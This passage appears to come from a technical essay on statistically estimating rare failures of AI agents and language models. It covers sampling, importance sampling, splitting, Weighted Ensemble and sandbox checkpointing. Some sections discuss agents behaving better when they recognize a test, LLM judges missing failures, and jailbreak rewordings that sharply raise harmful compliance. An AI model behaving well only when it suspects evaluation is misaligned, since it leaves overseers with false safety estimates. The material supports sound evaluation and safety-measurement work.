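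The size of the "other" branch also depends on how finely the analyst divides the rest. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which studies collections of prompts, found that whether new classes stop appearing depends on how finely they are drawn, not on the task. With 538 categories of failure, new ones keep appearing for thousands of sessions. With only two classes, "the photographs survive" and "the photographs are lost", no "other" branch is needed. The tree then has a single branch point, and the analyst can estimate its probabilities by running the agent many times and counting each outcome.

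## What does sampling whole trajectories give, and where does it fail?

Direct sampling means running the agent n times without changing it and dividing the number of failures by n. If the agent's true failure probability is p, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

The number of branches doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent with a million options at each step needs no more runs than an agent with two, as long as both fail equally often. Doubling the number of steps in a task roughly doubles the compute each run takes, but it squares the number of paths in a tree.

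The 50-step agent loses the photographs in about one run in 800, and a tree of its 5,001 most probable paths contained none of these losses. Sampling 5,001 runs instead would produce about six losses, with a 0.3% chance of producing none. An estimate based on six losses would have a relative error of about 41%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 84,000 runs.

Rarer failures need far more runs. At p = 10⁻⁵, estimating p with a 10% error takes about 10 million runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 190 years of computer time, or ten weeks on a thousand machines. At p = 10⁻⁹, it takes about 100 billion runs.

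### When no run fails

If an agent has failure rate u, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

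| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items. Finding no failures in a test of that size is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence that it is below one in 100,000.

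Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two failure rates. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. If p is 1%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. When failures are rarer, a clean test can shift the odds less than a test with one failure. If p is 0.1%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by only 1.3, while a single failure in the 520 trials would multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5.

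All of this assumes independent runs. Repeated runs of one task are independent evidence about that task, but they say much less about other tasks. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 to 1. If the 3,000 clean runs consist of 25 runs on each of 120 tasks, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 880 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. If all the runs of a task always ended the same way, they would count as only 120.

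Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. A developer that reports 0% without the number of trials may have seen some failures and rounded down.

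### What sampling finds and what it loses

Sampling can reveal a failure that nobody listed beforehand, as long as somebody recognizes it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. OpenAI uses this method before releasing models and reports that it has found new forms of misbehaviour and improved estimates of known ones.

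Sampled runs are harder to interpret than a tree, though. A reactor tree shows which combinations of failures lead to damage, and an engineer can check whether a better pump would help by changing one probability and recalculating. After 5,001 runs of the disk-clearing agent, the analyst has six long transcripts that end badly. In all six, the agent may move the photographs into a temporary folder, but it might also do so in many runs that end well, so the six transcripts alone don't show how much that step matters.

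Sampling reveals only the failures that occur in the sample. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 97% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs. The upper bound of 0.1% allows for such a failure but doesn't show what it would look like or how to prevent it. An engineer who suspects a particular failure can put it in a tree, however improbable it is.

### Sampling from an altered agent

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose. The analyst runs an altered agent that fails more often and gives each run a weight to correct for the alteration:

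estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = P(runᵢ) / Q(runᵢ)

Here P is the probability of the run under the real agent, Q is its probability under the altered one, and fᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the real agent deletes the photographs once in 100,000 runs and the altered agent deletes them once in ten. If the alteration makes every such run 10,000 times as likely, each deletion gets a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 runs, the analyst sees about 100 deletions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, the true rate. The relative error is 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million runs to get the same relative error.

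Suppose there are two equally likely ways to lose the photographs, a delete command and a script, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The altered agent uses the delete command in 10% of runs, but its probability of writing the script has fallen to 10⁻⁷. In nearly every experiment of 1,000 runs, the script never appears, and the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value. In about one experiment in 10,000, the script appears in a single run, which has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 5%, 5,000 times the true value. The method is still right on average over many experiments, but an analyst runs only one and will almost certainly get an estimate that looks stable but is too low.

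For an agent, the weight is a product over all its steps:

w = the product, over all steps t, of P(actionₜ | history) / Q(actionₜ | history)

The probabilities of the computer's responses cancel out of the weight, because the same command after the same history gives each result with the same probability whichever model issued it. This is an advantage over a tree, which needs a probability for everything the agent might read. But small differences between the models multiply over a long run. If the real agent is 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

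Angell and colleagues create their altered model by steering, which means they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference, and add it to the model's activity while it writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the altered model further from the original. To limit this mismatch, they can blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 direct samples would usually include no harmful answers.

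The method requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations but haven't tested it.

### Iterative Unalignment

Steering needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which may not exist if the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model without them. They start with a copy of the real model and repeat these steps 300 times:

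1. The copy writes 128 texts.
2. A surrogate score measures how strongly the copy leans toward the event, even in texts where it doesn't happen. For an event such as "the text contains this word", the score is the average log-probability of the word at each position.
3. A penalty measures how far the copy's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original's.
4. Training adjusts the copy to raise the score and lower the penalty. If the weights of the texts become too uneven, the penalty gets stronger.

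The researchers then stop training, draw fresh texts from the copy and reweight them.

They tested this on 319 harmless events whose probabilities can be checked, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. To check them, they had the original model write about a million texts and added up the probability it gave the token at each position before the token first appeared. This gives a precise answer even if the token never appears in those texts. In one case, GPT-2 Small had a probability of 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ of writing the odd token "soDeliveryDate" within ten tokens. The altered model wrote it in 26% of its texts, and reweighting gave an estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁸.

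The savings depended heavily on the event. These results are for ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, and the number of texts is what each method needed to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time:

| Event | Probability | Texts, direct sampling | Texts, altered model | Computing time, direct ÷ altered (including training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
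| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| one rare token (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |

Because of training, the method needed about 60 times as much compute as simple sampling for the most common event. It needed far less than sampling for the rarest event, and still only about 1/950 as much when the texts were 50 tokens long. An estimate within a factor of ten is loose, but it would still be useful for a failure that might happen once in a million runs or once in a billion.

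An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, and the larger of the two models tested, Gemma-2, has only 2.6 billion parameters. The surrogate score is another difficulty, because it must not leave out any important route to the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that for an agent that gains extra permissions and then destroys data, the score could reward delete commands. It doesn't matter much if the score also rewards harmless deletions, because the final count ignores them. But a score that rewarded `rm` could train the altered agent away from deleting files with a script, and the estimate would then go wrong as it did in the invented example. Weights that look healthy don't rule this out, because the neglected route is missing from the sample.

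### Rare texts from a story model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) changed the sampling procedure but not the model. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They measured this with a readability index based on word and sentence length.

Their program takes a story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours a high index. Over many repetitions, each story appears with a probability proportional to

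P(story) × e^(bφ)

where φ is the index and b sets the strength of the bias. The program raises b in ten stages, and the analysts then combine the stories from all the stages and reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million stories directly, using about the same number of tokens. The biased method gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure. Some of the estimates for the rarest texts still changed a lot when the program ran twice as long, so they trust them only to the right order of magnitude.

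Surprisingly, the highest-scoring stories were gibberish, including one with a character called "Trurururu" whose name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model assigned such text a fairly high probability. Somebody listing the ways a children's story could become hard to read would probably have thought of long words and convoluted sentences rather than gibberish.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it through an API. But it depends on a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried the method on five of their token events, with somewhat more computing time than their own method. It worked for the two most common events. It found no examples of the other three, which had probabilities below 10⁻⁵, so it estimated those probabilities as zero.

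Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the same problem in a different setting, where the inputs are random and the model always chooses its most likely token. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and returned zero, while another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. A zero from a failed search looks just like a zero from a safe model. (Splitting, which *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses, copies promising partial runs of the unaltered model instead.)

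### Test tasks and real tasks

An estimate with a tiny error can still be wrong about real use, because it applies only to tasks like those in the test. An agent that loses photographs only when they are in a folder called "temp" would pass any number of runs on computers without such a folder. Kaur points out that a test with no failures sets no limit on failures in real use unless the analyst can show how the test tasks relate to real ones. In Kaur's comparison, prompts from two safety tests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries.

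A precise estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests and then estimated how often five others would comply. Phi-4 had a probability of about one in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The probability was 19% for the most effective of 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Few rewordings will have such a large effect.

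Replaying real conversations reduces the mismatch. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, was a reasonable substitute for its own data, with 95% of the rates measured on it falling within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. Replaying an agent's work would also require a copy of the machine it worked on.

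### Mistakes by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide which runs failed, and with thousands of runs it is usually another language model. If the judge catches a share s of the real failures and correctly passes a share c of the safe runs, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the measured failure rate is

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

When failures are rare, the false alarms in the second term can far exceed the first term. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe items. About half of the flagged items are then false alarms. At a true rate of one in 100,000, the rate measured with the same judge would be about 100 times too high. People could check every flagged run, but 10 million runs would produce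 about 10,000 to check.

That check wouldn't find the failures the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defects present. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero.

When the judge does flag something, an analyst who knows s and c can solve the equation for p. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, makes this correction for a judge that flags too much. Its main results also include a lower bound based only on violations that a program can verify. The photographs are an easy case because a program can compare the files before and after each run. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether an email gave away a secret.

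### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave better when it suspects a test. If it fails once in 100 real tasks but only once in 10,000 tasks that look like tests, it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure. The analyst would then report a failure rate below 0.1%. More test runs would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. A tree built from the same runs would have the same problem, because its branch probabilities would come from the agent's behaviour in tests.

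It is unclear how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. In one study, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, while in another, this awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

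Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But the report warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that it is a test, according to Williams and colleagues.

Some clues may be impossible to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares test runs with real coding sessions by the institute's staff. It notes that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI agents. An agent given such a task has reason to suspect a test, even if the files on the disk are realistic.

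## Can sampling be steered toward rare failures?

In direct sampling, nearly all runs end well, and importance sampling needs an altered agent that covers every important route to the failure. Splitting uses the agent unaltered. The analyst pauses a batch of runs partway through, copies the ones that seem closest to failure, drops some of the others and lets the copies continue separately. This is a kind of branching, since several continuations start from the same saved point, as in a dynamic event tree. But the analyst doesn't have to list the continuations or assign them probabilities, because the agent generates them as it runs.

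### Copying the runs that come close

In the disk example, the photographs are in place, in a temporary folder or gone, and each move from one class to the next has a probability of 0.001 per step. An analyst could use splitting like this:

1. Start 1,000 runs of the 50-step agent. In about 49 of them, the agent moves the photographs into a temporary folder.
2. Save each of those 49 runs at the step where that happens.
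3. Start 1,000 new continuations from the saved runs, about 20 from each, and follow them to the end. In about 24 of them, the agent empties the temporary folders.

The estimate is 0.049 × 0.024, or about 0.0012, which is the right answer. Adding up weights gives the same result. The 49 saved runs together have 4.9% of the probability, so each of the 1,000 copies made from them has a weight of 0.0049%, and the 24 copies that end in a loss have a combined weight of about 0.12%.

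Splitting gives a relative error of about 26% with 1,000 full runs and 1,000 continuations, each about half the length of a full run. Direct sampling would need about 12,700 full runs to reach the same error.

The savings are much larger for rarer failures. If a run has to pass through m stages before it fails, then

P(failure) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where each factor is the probability of reaching a stage from the one before. An event tree multiplies along its paths in the same way, but here the analyst estimates each factor by counting. In the ideal case, every run that reaches a stage has the same chance of reaching the next one. With N runs per stage, the relative error is then roughly

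√(Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (N pᵢ))

If a failure requires passing through five stages, each with a probability of 0.1, it happens once in 100,000 runs. Splitting with 1,000 partial runs per stage, or 5,000 in total, gives an error of √0.045, or about 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million full runs to match that. With nine such stages, the failure happens once in a billion runs, and splitting would need 9,000 partial runs for an error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion full runs for the same error.

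Copying runs partway through has two limitations in practice. Copies of one run share everything that happened before the copying, so 1,000 continuations of 49 runs are weaker evidence than 1,000 continuations of 1,000 different runs. Some failures also have no intermediate stage. If an agent that has behaved normally suddenly types a command that erases the disk, there is no earlier moment when the run looked worth copying. An analyst could pause the model partway through the command, but that helps only if the first few tokens already make the erasure more likely.

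### Dropping runs without bias

Splitting and a probability cutoff both discard branches. A cutoff can only underestimate the probability of failure, because it leaves any failures on the dropped branches out of the total. Splitting drops runs at random and transfers their weight to the remaining runs.

Suppose two partial runs each have a weight of 0.1, and one of them will end in failure. The analyst tosses a coin to decide which one to keep and raises its weight to 0.2. The failure then contributes either 0.2 or nothing to the estimate, which averages to 0.1, the failing run's original weight. If a cutoff removed both runs instead, the failure would always contribute nothing.

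Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved this property for a widely used version of splitting, which sets its stages as it goes along. A score function measures how close a run is to failure, and the procedure is:

1. Start N runs and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Remove the run with the lowest of these highest scores.
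3. Pick one of the other runs at random and copy it up to the moment when it passed the removed run's highest score. Continue the copy from there with fresh randomness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every run ends in failure.

With N runs, each replacement multiplies the estimated failure probability by 1 − 1/N, so after J replacements it is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. With 100 runs, reaching a failure that has a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 1,150 replacements.

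The estimate is right on average for any score function and any number of runs. The proof covers processes whose next state depends only on the present one. An agent qualifies if its "state" includes the full text it has read as well as the machine it works on. The software also has to handle ties correctly, because several runs can share the highest score. Bréhier and colleagues found that mishandled ties can distort the results considerably. When the score has only three values, as in the disk example, nearly every comparison is a tie.

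As with importance sampling, an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong nearly every time. If the score rises for delete commands but not for scripts, the software will usually drop the runs that are about to lose the photographs through a script, and most estimates will be too low. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". In some of their experiments, two score functions gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap, because they had repeated the procedure too few times.

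Because every score function gives the right answer on average, an analyst can check an estimate by trying several. If the results differ by more than their error bars, at least one of them needs more repetitions. This check doesn't work with a cutoff, because two different settings can leave out the same failures.

### The best score contains the answer

The ideal score is the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything that has happened in it so far. If the photographs are in a temporary folder and h steps remain, that probability is 1 − 0.999ʰ. With 40 steps left, it is 3.9%. With one step left, it is 0.1%, slightly less than the 0.12% for a run that hasn't started. A score based only on which folder the photographs are in would therefore waste copies on runs that are almost over.

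Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, calculated how much the score matters when the number of runs is large. With the ideal score and N runs, the relative error for a failure of probability p is

√(−ln p / N)

For p = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 runs, this is about 11% and requires about 11,500 replacements. With the worst possible score, the variance is up to twice that of direct sampling with N runs, and the replacements take extra computation. A score unrelated to failure makes the software discard independent runs and replace them with near-duplicates. The proof is for processes that change continuously, such as a molecule in motion, so the factor of two may not hold for an agent.

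Nobody can calculate the ideal score for a language model. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues explain, it would have to satisfy

g(text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far) × g(text so far + next token)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and g is 1 for a finished text that counts as a failure and 0 for any other. For GPT-2 Small and a text of only ten tokens, that means adding up about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Before the first token, g is the probability of failure itself, so anyone who could compute the score would have no need for splitting. Training a second model to predict the score runs into the shortage of failures again, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs supplies one example per 100,000 runs.

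Analysts therefore need a substitute. It doesn't have to be an accurate probability, but it must tell promising runs from hopeless ones.

### Weighted Ensemble

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues took a form of splitting from protein simulations and applied it to language models. The software keeps a fixed number of partial responses, each with a weight, and repeats four steps:

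1. **Extend.** The unaltered model continues every partial response to the next checkpoint.
2. **Group.** The software sorts the responses into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. **Resample.** It gives each group about the same number of places and fills them by drawing at random from the group's members, so that some responses disappear and others appear several times.
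4. **Reweight.** It divides the group's total weight equally among the responses drawn.

At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the responses that count as failures.

Suppose that 1,000 runs of the disk-clearing agent have reached a checkpoint. The photographs are in place in 950 of them and in a temporary folder in the other 50. After resampling, there are 500 runs of each kind. Each run with the photographs in place now has a weight of 0.0019, and each run with them in a temporary folder has a weight of 0.0001. The total weight is still 1, but ten times as many runs now continue from the dangerous situation, in which the photographs are in a temporary folder.

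The team first tested the method by estimating how often TinyStories-33M wrote toxic children's stories. The prompt described a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in the living room, and a classifier scored the finished stories for toxicity. Of 1,048,576 stories sampled directly, about 12 in a million (1.24 × 10⁻⁵) were toxic. Each Weighted Ensemble estimate was limited to 14,336 samples. Direct sampling with that many would find no toxic stories 84% of the time.

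| How the software grouped partial stories | Average estimate | Estimates of zero | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal activity averaged over all tokens so far (layer 4), then toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Model's internal activity at the latest token (layer 3), then toxicity score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
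| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |

An efficiency of 2.16 means direct sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples to reach the same precision. Random grouping did much worse than direct sampling, although its efficiency figure is rough because so few estimates were above zero.

The toxicity score was a poor guide to which stories would become toxic because the classifier measures how toxic the text already is, and the opening of such a story can look innocent. The model's internal activity apparently contains an earlier sign of what is coming, so the most efficient version grouped stories by internal activity up to the eighth checkpoint and by toxicity score after that.

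The gain is small compared with the ideal five-stage case, where splitting saved a factor of more than 400. Even with the best grouping, a single estimate was typically off by about 160% of the true value, and getting the error down to 10% would take around 3.7 million samples. The reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ is also uncertain, since it is based on only 13 of 1,048,576 stories. The best grouping was identified by comparing several, so an analyst who had to choose one beforehand could expect to do somewhat worse.

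Weighted Ensemble beat two methods that steer the model toward the event and reweight the results: Angell and colleagues' importance sampling, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide partial texts toward a goal. Judging by the spread of their estimates, these two methods were roughly 0.6 and 0.5 times as efficient as direct sampling on this prompt, respectively.

### Jailbreaks and changing definitions

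The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and 10,000 direct samples as the reference. Here Liu and colleagues chose one form of internal activity for all the requests, based on the story results. These are the average estimates of how often the model complied:

| Type of request | Reference | Weighted Ensemble, internal activity then score | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Angell and colleagues' method |
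|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.77% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.06% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.40% | 0.57% |

Weighted Ensemble with internal activity came closest in every row, but these failures are common enough for direct sampling to handle. For illegal goods, the rarest of the three, direct sampling with 1,024 samples would have a typical error of about 62%, while the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied by about 27% of the reference. The corresponding figures were about 19% and 20% for disinformation, and 16% and 20% for hate. So the method helped with illegal goods and made little difference to the others, roughly as the theory predicts. The comparison is loose because there were only five repetitions.

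Most outside analysts can't use the full method because they don't have access to the model's internal activity. The version that uses only the score works through an API, and on these requests it did about as well as Angell and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping partial responses with a separate text-embedding model instead, but they haven't tested this.

Weighted Ensemble also has an advantage over importance sampling when the definition of failure changes after the runs are finished. For a story about a rhinoceros, the team lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and recounted the old samples under the new definition. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference on average, while the two steering methods' estimates were about 60% too low.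 A model steered toward very toxic stories rarely writes the mildly toxic ones that the new definition also counts. Weighted Ensemble takes every story from the original model, so its weights remain valid for any definition.

This could be useful for agents, because people often recognize a kind of harm only after they have seen it. An analyst might decide afterwards that replacing the photographs with low-resolution copies also counts as losing them. The old runs would still give an unbiased estimate, but it would be precise only if the software had happened to copy runs heading for that kind of loss.

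### Splitting over prompts

The methods so far hold the prompt fixed and rely on randomness in the model's output. Splitting can also search through prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long responses. Their software, RARETRAP, represents each prompt as a point in a mathematical space, so it can change a prompt slightly by moving the point. It sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get 900 new ones, rejecting any change that drops the response below the current length threshold. It repeats these steps with a higher threshold each time.

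With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and 8,118, and finally to the target of 20,000. About a third of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target, which gives an estimate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

after 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. The team needed no access to either model's internals. In four cases involving other models, they checked the method against direct sampling, and the averages agreed.

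These probabilities are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts are random strings of tokens. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The estimates can also depend heavily on how the random prompts are generated. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extremely repetitive text was 5% with one generator and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a standard for comparing models, not as forecasts.

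Response length is also an unusually convenient score, since a response must reach 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Some agent failures have a similar measure of severity, such as the number of irreplaceable files deleted. Others, such as sending a password to a stranger, either happen or don't, so they have no such measure.

### Splitting in a model's internal activity

Two other methods search a model's internal activity instead of text. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a particular rare token will be a model's most likely next token on random inputs. Their method, GA-AMLS, scores each pattern of internal activity by the margin between the target token and the most likely alternative. At each stage, it keeps the patterns with the best margins and changes them slightly, until the target is the most likely next token.

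The tests covered 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, in models with one, two and four layers. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier method that works on internal activity. However, it generates patterns from a simplified statistical description of the model's activity, not from real inputs. Errors in that description made the estimates wrong, and some were far too low. Splitting is guaranteed to be right on average only if the software copies real runs.

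*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to agents, because its data are 20-turn conversations. In each one, a model tries to talk Llama-3.1-8B into giving a harmful answer, and a judge model checks the replies. SCARCE uses the judge's internal activity as the score, on the theory that replies on the verge of being harmful will produce similar activity in it. Its average error was 2.6%.

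That figure is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the reference probabilities were themselves uncertain by about 28%, as the team points out. The failures also weren't rare in the data. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers made failures rare by assuming that, for example, only one user in 1,000 is an attacker. The method also needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless replies to calibrate its estimates, and those examples have to match the kind of attack. When the team moved to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error was about 42%, compared with 2.9% after recalibration.

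If SCARCE's assumptions hold, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate of the probability of the event it tracks is ever more than 20 times too high. SCARCE doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low, although that limit would be more useful for safety.

GA-AMLS and SCARCE avoid continuing thousands of texts, but they depend on a fitted approximation of the model. Weighted Ensemble runs the continuations, and its estimates remain unbiased even if the grouping is poor. For an agent, Weighted Ensemble seems safer, because an inaccurate approximation could hide a whole route to failure.

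### Copying an agent halfway through a task

The software can copy a half-written story by copying only the text. To copy an agent's run, it must also copy the machine's files, installed programs and running processes, all from the same moment. If it restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory may still refer to files that no longer exist.

Tree search and reinforcement learning also require many copies of half-finished runs, so engineers have already worked on this problem. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one step by a coding agent changes, on average, about 12% of the memory in use and 0.005% of the files on its machine. Their software therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current files and writes later changes to a new layer on top, so it can go back by switching to an earlier layer. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy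 in memory and starts new copies that share its data until one of them changes something.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, which it does while the agent is waiting for the language model. Restoring a state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory. DeltaBox started up to 64 runs from a single state, taking no more than 5.1 milliseconds to start each one.

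How much would this speed matter for splitting? The five-stage example needs about 5,000 restored states. The times below count only the restoring:

| Method | Time per restore | Time for 5,000 restores |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 1.86 ms | 9 seconds |
| E2B, another sandbox | 425 ms | 35 minutes |
| Copying the files back and repeating the agent's actions | 14.2 seconds | 20 hours |

If each continuation runs for ten minutes, running the agents takes about 35 days of computer time, so even the slowest method in the table would add only a few percent. Fast copying matters more if the analyst wants a checkpoint after every tool call, because the number of restores then grows with the length of the run. With 1,000 runs and 50 checkpoints each, there could be 50,000 restores.

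Splitting also has to keep far more saved states than a depth-first search, because it may need one for every run in the batch. Saving only the changes between states takes much less storage.

The copies must also diverge after they restart. They normally do, because a language model samples its tokens with some randomness, but an agent with very little randomness would produce nearly identical continuations. Raising the temperature would make them differ more, but it would also change the agent being tested.

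### What a sandbox can't rewind

Many agents also use services outside their sandbox, such as a calendar, a company database or an email account. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLANARIAN* that DeltaBox and similar systems don't cover these services. After a restore, a report on the agent's disk might list a database as unchanged when the agent has already updated it.

Their own system deals with this by recording how to undo each outside action. For example, the software saves the old values before the agent changes a database row, and restores them when somebody rolls the run back. In tests on system and database administration, managing the saved states added 1% to 3% to task time.

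Being able to undo a change is enough for an agent to correct a mistake, but not for splitting, where hundreds of copies have to continue from the same situation without affecting one another. Each copy needs its own version of every service it can change. If they all use one live calendar and one copy deletes a meeting, the meeting is missing for the rest, and the runs are no longer independent.

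Some actions can't be undone. Once the agent has sent an email, somebody may have read it. Connecting runs to real bank accounts is a particularly bad idea with splitting, because splitting favors runs that are about to go wrong. The analyst would have to replace outside services with simulated ones, which again raises the worry that the agent will notice it is in a test.

Splitting would require keeping one of Planarian's features off. After a rollback, Planarian gives the harness a description of the restored state and of how earlier attempts from there turned out, to add to the agent's text. This helps an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but in splitting, each copy has to start with exactly the history that the original had. The added text would make the copies behave differently from the original run, and the weights would no longer be correct.

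### Finding a score for an agent

Copying is mostly an engineering problem, and much of it is solved for agents that stay inside a sandbox. Finding a good score is harder. The simplest candidate, a program that checks whether the photographs are gone, returns the same result for every run until they are. The toxicity score on the opening of a story has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

An analyst could use hand-made classes with risk estimates like those of ProbGuard, the monitor for household agents. Such estimates may be far off because they come from so few runs. This matters a great deal if the analyst reports them as the risk. It matters much less if the analyst only uses them to choose which runs to copy, because a bad estimate would then waste some computing time but wouldn't bias the result.

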